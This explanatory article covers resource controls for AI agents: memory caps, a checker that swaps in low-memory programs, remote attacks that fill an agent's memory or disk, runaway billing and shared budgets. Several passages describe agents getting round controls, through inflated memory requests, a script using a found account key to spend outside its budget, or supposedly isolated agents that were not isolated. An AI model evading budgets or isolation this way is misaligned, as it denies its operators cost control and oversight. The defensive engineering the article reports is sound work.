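Feedback helped somewhat when Tran and colleagues had a model rewrite 50 functions. Specific advice about efficiency reduced the warnings from 1.26 to 1.12 per function and raised an efficiency score from 0.29 to 0.39. A score of 0.5 means no better or worse than the original function, so even with advice, more of the rewrites lost efficiency than gained it. The researchers still conclude that better instructions can fix much of the problem. Kelly Blincoe, a software engineering researcher quoted in LeadDev's *AI code is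 correct and still costs you more* (2026), expects the code to keep improving but thinks that fitting it into an existing system will remain difficult.

A resource limit can't catch an excess of 5% or 8%, because any workable limit leaves more slack than that. Limits are useful for larger differences, such as the difference between reading a file line by line and loading all of it into memory.

### How much memory should a run get?

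Many hosts give each run little memory by default. *SkillEffect* (Wang and Shi, 2026) reports that the cloud platform Modal requests 128 MiB unless the customer asks for more, and that Amazon's Lambda also starts at 128 MB. Cloudflare Workers can't use more than 128 MB. E2B, which sells sandboxes for agents, starts at 512 MiB.

Coding agents often need far more memory. The tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured peaked at between 197 MB and 4 GB. Memory also limited how many agents could share a machine. At a peak of 2 to 4 GB each, 32 to 64 agents fit on a machine with 128 GB, although each used on average less than 14% of one processor core.

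A single fixed cap works badly for these agents because their memory use peaks for only a second or two. If the host sets the cap at the peak, more than 90% of the reserved memory goes unused. If it sets the cap near the average, the operating system kills the run during a burst, and the agent loses the context it has built up. Retries make this worse. In one case, they left 502 MB of memory unreleased, so a cap that was adequate for the first attempt might be too low for the fifth.

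Zheng and colleagues propose setting a memory allowance for each command instead. A command that inspects a project's history needed about 13.5 MB on average, while one that runs its tests could need more than 500 MB. *TideSand* (2026) describes a version of their controller with three levels: 256 MiB for file tools and light commands, 1 GiB for downloading packages, and the sandbox's full limit for everything else. A program that exceeds its allowance is slowed down rather than killed, and the agent can repeat the command and declare that it needs more memory. In an early test, the original controller cut the 95th-percentile response time of high-priority agents by 29% when memory was short.

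The method depends on agents declaring their needs honestly. A hostile agent could always ask for the highest level, but the sandbox's hard limit would still apply.

### Replacing a program with one that needs less memory

A memory cap can stop a program that needs too much memory, but it can't produce the answer the user wanted. SkillEffect tries to enforce the cap and still produce the answer, by recognising certain programs that use a lot of memory and running equivalents that need less.

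Suppose an agent writes a program that loads 750,000 log entries, sorts them by risk and returns the 64 riskiest. It needs about 772 MiB of memory. A program that reads the entries one at a time and keeps only the 64 riskiest so far gives the same answer with about 16 MiB. SkillEffect replaces the first program with the second.

1. The agent submits its Python program and names the input file, which nobody may change from then on.
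2. A component called the builder proposes a low-memory version and a bound on its memory. The builder can be a language model, because the host doesn't have to trust it.
3. A checker compares the agent's program with a short register of known computations. When exactly one fits, the checker reads the program and the file for itself, and rebuilds the low-memory version and its bound. The proposal has to match the result exactly.
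4. The host reserves the amount of memory in the bound and runs the rebuilt version in a small interpreter, under a hard cap set by the operating system.
5. The host releases the output only if it passes a test written for that computation and the run stayed within its limits.

If no known computation fits, or more than one does, SkillEffect doesn't run the program. The agent can then try a different program or ask for more memory. The division of work resembles that in proof-carrying code, except that the checker derives the bound again instead of reading a proof.

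Wang and Shi tested 24 tasks, four for each of six types of data, such as spreadsheets, tables and DNA sequences. They fixed six memory caps in advance and ran every task three times at each cap. A task counted as complete only if all three runs gave the right answer.

| Memory cap | Tasks completed by the direct version | Tasks completed by the low-memory version |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MiB | 0 | 12 |
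| 128 MiB | 0 | 24 |
| 256 MiB | 4 | 24 |
| 512 MiB | 20 | 24 |
| 1,024 MiB | 20 | 24 |
| 2,048 MiB | 24 | 24 |

The low-memory versions in this test came from a reference implementation, without the independent checker. In a smaller trial, the complete system ran five kinds of computation three times each under a 128 MiB memory cap, and all 15 runs finished with the right answer. In the log example, which the researchers added later, the replacement also succeeded in all three runs at 128 MiB, while the operating system killed the original program every time.

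The low-memory versions were also faster. With enough memory for both, they took a median of 19% less time.

### How far to trust the checker

To test the checker, the researchers altered valid proposals in 500 ways. In 200 cases they changed what the low-memory version computed, and in 80 they understated its memory use. They also recalculated each proposal's digital fingerprints so that the checker couldn't reject it just because a fingerprint was outdated. The checker rejected all 500 altered proposals and accepted all 60 valid ones.

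This is good evidence that the checker does what its designers intended. It is weaker evidence that the checker would stop an attacker, because the researchers chose the alterations themselves and didn't search for one that the checker would miss. They also point out that nothing limits how long the checker spends reading a hostile program, so a host would have to add that limit.

The bound for each of the five computations was just over 80 MiB. Of this, 64 MiB was a fixed allowance for the interpreter and related software, and 16 MiB was for reading and writing. Only the small remainder was calculated from the program and its input. The fixed allowances depend on measurements of one software setup, so a host with a different setup has to measure again. They are also generous, since four of the computations peaked at about 15 MiB. A host that reserved 80 MiB for each of those four could run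 only about a fifth as many at once as their actual use would allow.

Each new kind of computation needs more code that someone must audit. To support spreadsheets, the researchers added 216 lines to the checker, 63 to the interpreter, 12 to connect them, and 197 for the untrusted builder. The register has six kinds of computation so far and no entry for the customer-records program, so SkillEffect would return that program to the agent. Even if someone added an entry, the bound would cover memory and would not shorten the 83-minute running time.

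Checking can also take as long as running the program, and the theorem on time budgets shows that this is sometimes unavoidable. With spreadsheets, it happens because the checker reads the whole file to establish the facts it needs, which took about 41.7 seconds, and then the program reads it again, which took 41.6 seconds.

SkillEffect handles only programs that read local data and always give the same result. Payments, emails and other remote effects are outside the system.

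Qwen2.5-14B often failed to write low-memory programs in two tests. In the first, it got no feedback about memory and chose to load the whole input in all 16 of its tool calls. In the second, it wrote a correct low-memory program for only nine of the 24 tasks, even though every prompt told it to save memory. The model is small and dated, so today's agents would probably do much better.

When the host controls all the tools, a simpler alternative is to offer only low-memory ones. Wang and Shi did this by removing the option to load everything. Two models then chose the right action in 46 of 48 cases, and every resulting run succeeded under a 24 MiB cap. SkillEffect is more useful when agents write their own code or use older tools that the host can't redesign.

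### Ten thousand one-minute programs

A cap on each run doesn't limit the number of runs. Suppose a host stops every program after one minute, and an agent starts 10,000 programs that each finish just in time. Together they use

10,000 × 1 minute = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours,

or about seven days of compute. No program has broken its limit. If the host runs many of them at once, the work finishes sooner, but it uses the same amount of compute.

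*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports this weakness in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents that people use through a website. The attacker was an ordinary remote user who could only send the agent messages. The researchers built a tool that searches an agent's code for places where it stores data, then writes requests designed to fill the memory or disk. The tool found 36 previously unknown flaws, and in each case the agent stopped responding.

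One of the agents could download files for tasks such as literature reviews. Each download stopped after 30 seconds, which in practice meant about 300 MB, and each chat session allowed about ten messages. But the agent never deleted the files, and a user could always open a new session. Thirty-four downloads over four sessions are enough to fill a 10 GB disk, the size the researchers used when an agent's documentation didn't specify one.

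The kind of limit a host needs depends on how long the agent keeps data. Luo and colleagues found 2,025 places where agents might store too much. The agent releases the data after one reply in 77% of them, when the session ends in 14%, and never in the remaining 9%. A limit on each reply is enough only for data released after that reply. For files that stay on disk permanently, the host needs a limit on the total.

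AutoGPT, one of the agents in the study, now limits each download to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB, and deletes the folder when the task is finished. Deleting the folder stops files from building up over time, but many tasks running at once could still fill a disk, so the host also has to limit how many run together.

Strict limits can also block legitimate work. An agent reviewing a research field may need to download more papers than its quota allows, and developers often can't predict which files an agent will need later. An attacker can also use almost all of the space so that the next user's request exceeds the limit, and the records then make that user look responsible.

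### Bills that nobody expected

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with four agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team running the system noticed only when it received a $47,000 bill for model calls. The system had no spending limit and no rule for when the agents should stop.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from 2023 to 2026. Khan chose 21 projects that build software for agents, each with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, and searched their public problem reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". The search produced 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110. In 63 of these, users had actually spent too much. Most of the others were requests for a budget feature or admissions by developers that one was missing.

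Khan grouped all 110 reports by cause.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 |
| A growing context that the model has to process | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No feature for setting a budget | 12 |
| Work handed to several subagents at once | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

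These groups are only a rough guide, because a second person who sorted the same reports agreed only moderately with the first (0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The two agreed much more (0.84) on each report's type, such as an overspending case or a feature request.

One person accidentally spent about $2,150, and another lost $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck in a loop while condensing its context. Developers often fixed such faults within a day or two of a report, but at least one user had already lost money by then.

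Khan's collected cases show that overspending recurs in unrelated software, but we can't estimate from them how common it is, because he picked projects and reports that mentioned it. As a partial check, he went through 20 popular projects chosen without keywords about overspending and found possible cases in 12.

### Passing a budget down

Shared budgets limit the total. An agent receives one budget for the whole task, and anything it gives to a subagent comes out of that budget. If *B* is the agent's budget and *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are the shares of its *n* subagents, the rule is

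*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*.

Suppose the agent with the one-minute programs has a budget of 600 minutes. It keeps 60 in reserve and gives 180 to each of three subagents. Every program uses part of a share, and a subagent that creates more subagents has to divide its 180 minutes among them. Starting another program or subagent never adds minutes, so everything stops after at most 600 one-minute programs instead of 10,000. If a subagent finishes after 100 minutes, the other 80 go back to the shared reserve.

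Memory needs a slightly different rule because programs return it after use. SkillEffect reserves memory for each run and refuses a new run if the reservations would exceed the total. Wang and Shi deliberately caused 54 crashes across six stages of a run. Whenever a run crashed before the host had released the run's output, the host confirmed that the process was dead and reclaimed its memory.

Ye and Tan tested budgets for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. In each of 50 research tasks, one agent gathered material, another analysed it and a third wrote the report. The agents' shares of the budget never added up to more than the total, but one agent used 56,000 tokens when its share was 40,000. The reported "zero violations" therefore refers to how the system divided the budget, not to what each agent spent.

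The overshoot happened because the software learns how many tokens a call used only after the call ends. It can refuse the next call, but it can't stop the current one. If *k* agents can make calls at the same time and each call uses at most *m* tokens, the total can reach almost

*B* + *k* × *m*.

With a budget of 100,000 tokens, three agents and calls of up to 20,000, that is nearly 160,000.

In another experiment, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed solutions to 70 programming problems. They used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem with a budget and 34,606 without one. They solved 37 problems with the budget and 42 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Token use varied enormously between problems when there was no budget, which suggests that a few runaway cases account for much of the saving. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, because the agents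 with one were also told to be economical and were allowed only three attempts instead of six.

### When subagents spend at the same moment

Several subagents can overspend a shared budget if they check it at the same time. Khan demonstrated this with three subagents and a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each subagent tried to make one call costing 23 units. With a simple shared counter, all three checked the budget before any had recorded a cost, so each found enough left for its own call and went ahead. Together they spent 69 units in each of the 30 trials.

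Khan tried two remedies. The first is a lock, which lets only one subagent use the counter at a time. Before each call, the subagent also reserves the most that call might use, here 31 units. The second is to split the budget in advance, so that the subagents don't share a counter.

| Method | Budget | Calls made | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
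| Budget split in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget split in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Both remedies kept spending within the budget, but they can block different amounts of work. When Khan split 60 units among three subagents, each had 20, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so none made a call. With the lock, one subagent could reserve 31 of the 60 units.

Because programmers can forget a lock, Khan represents the budget as an affine value in Rust, which a program can use at most once. Spending from a budget replaces it with a smaller one, and splitting it replaces it with two parts. A program that copies a budget, spends the same one twice, or gives it to two subagents doesn't compile. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the faulty shared counter, and the compiler rejected all of them.

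The program enforces the spending limit with ordinary arithmetic as it runs, rejecting any call that reserves more than the remaining budget, while the type protects the bookkeeping. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter did just as well, as did Agent Contracts in a direct comparison. The type's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the rules, but most agent software is written in Python, and none of the 21 projects uses Rust.

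Khan gave five common setups a budget of two cents and a task that kept retrying. All five overspent in every one of 30 runs, while the Rust version never overspent. Some of the five limited the number of steps but not the price of each step. Others tracked spending but checked it only after each call.

The drawback of reserving money in advance is that the estimates have to be high. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a call really costs. In a trial with a real agent framework, 40 tasks and a limit of five cents, the program completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and left about one cent unspent. For models that reason at length before they answer, the estimate can be too low, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output doesn't cover. Khan recommends the provider's controls as the main protection for those models.

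All these schemes assume that an agent can't spend outside its share. Khan's type constrains only the Rust program that uses it. If an agent's script could find the key to the account, it could call the model directly, and the budget would never record the cost. A host also can't assume that its agents are separate, since METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents assumed to be isolated were not.

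Counting usage at a point every call must pass through, such as the provider's own servers, is safer because an agent can't get around a limit there by changing the code on its own machine. But one provider's limit doesn't cover spending with another, and it may not be able to divide a session's budget among several agents. A host that uses many agents and several providers therefore still has to keep its own accounts and give the agents no other way to pay.
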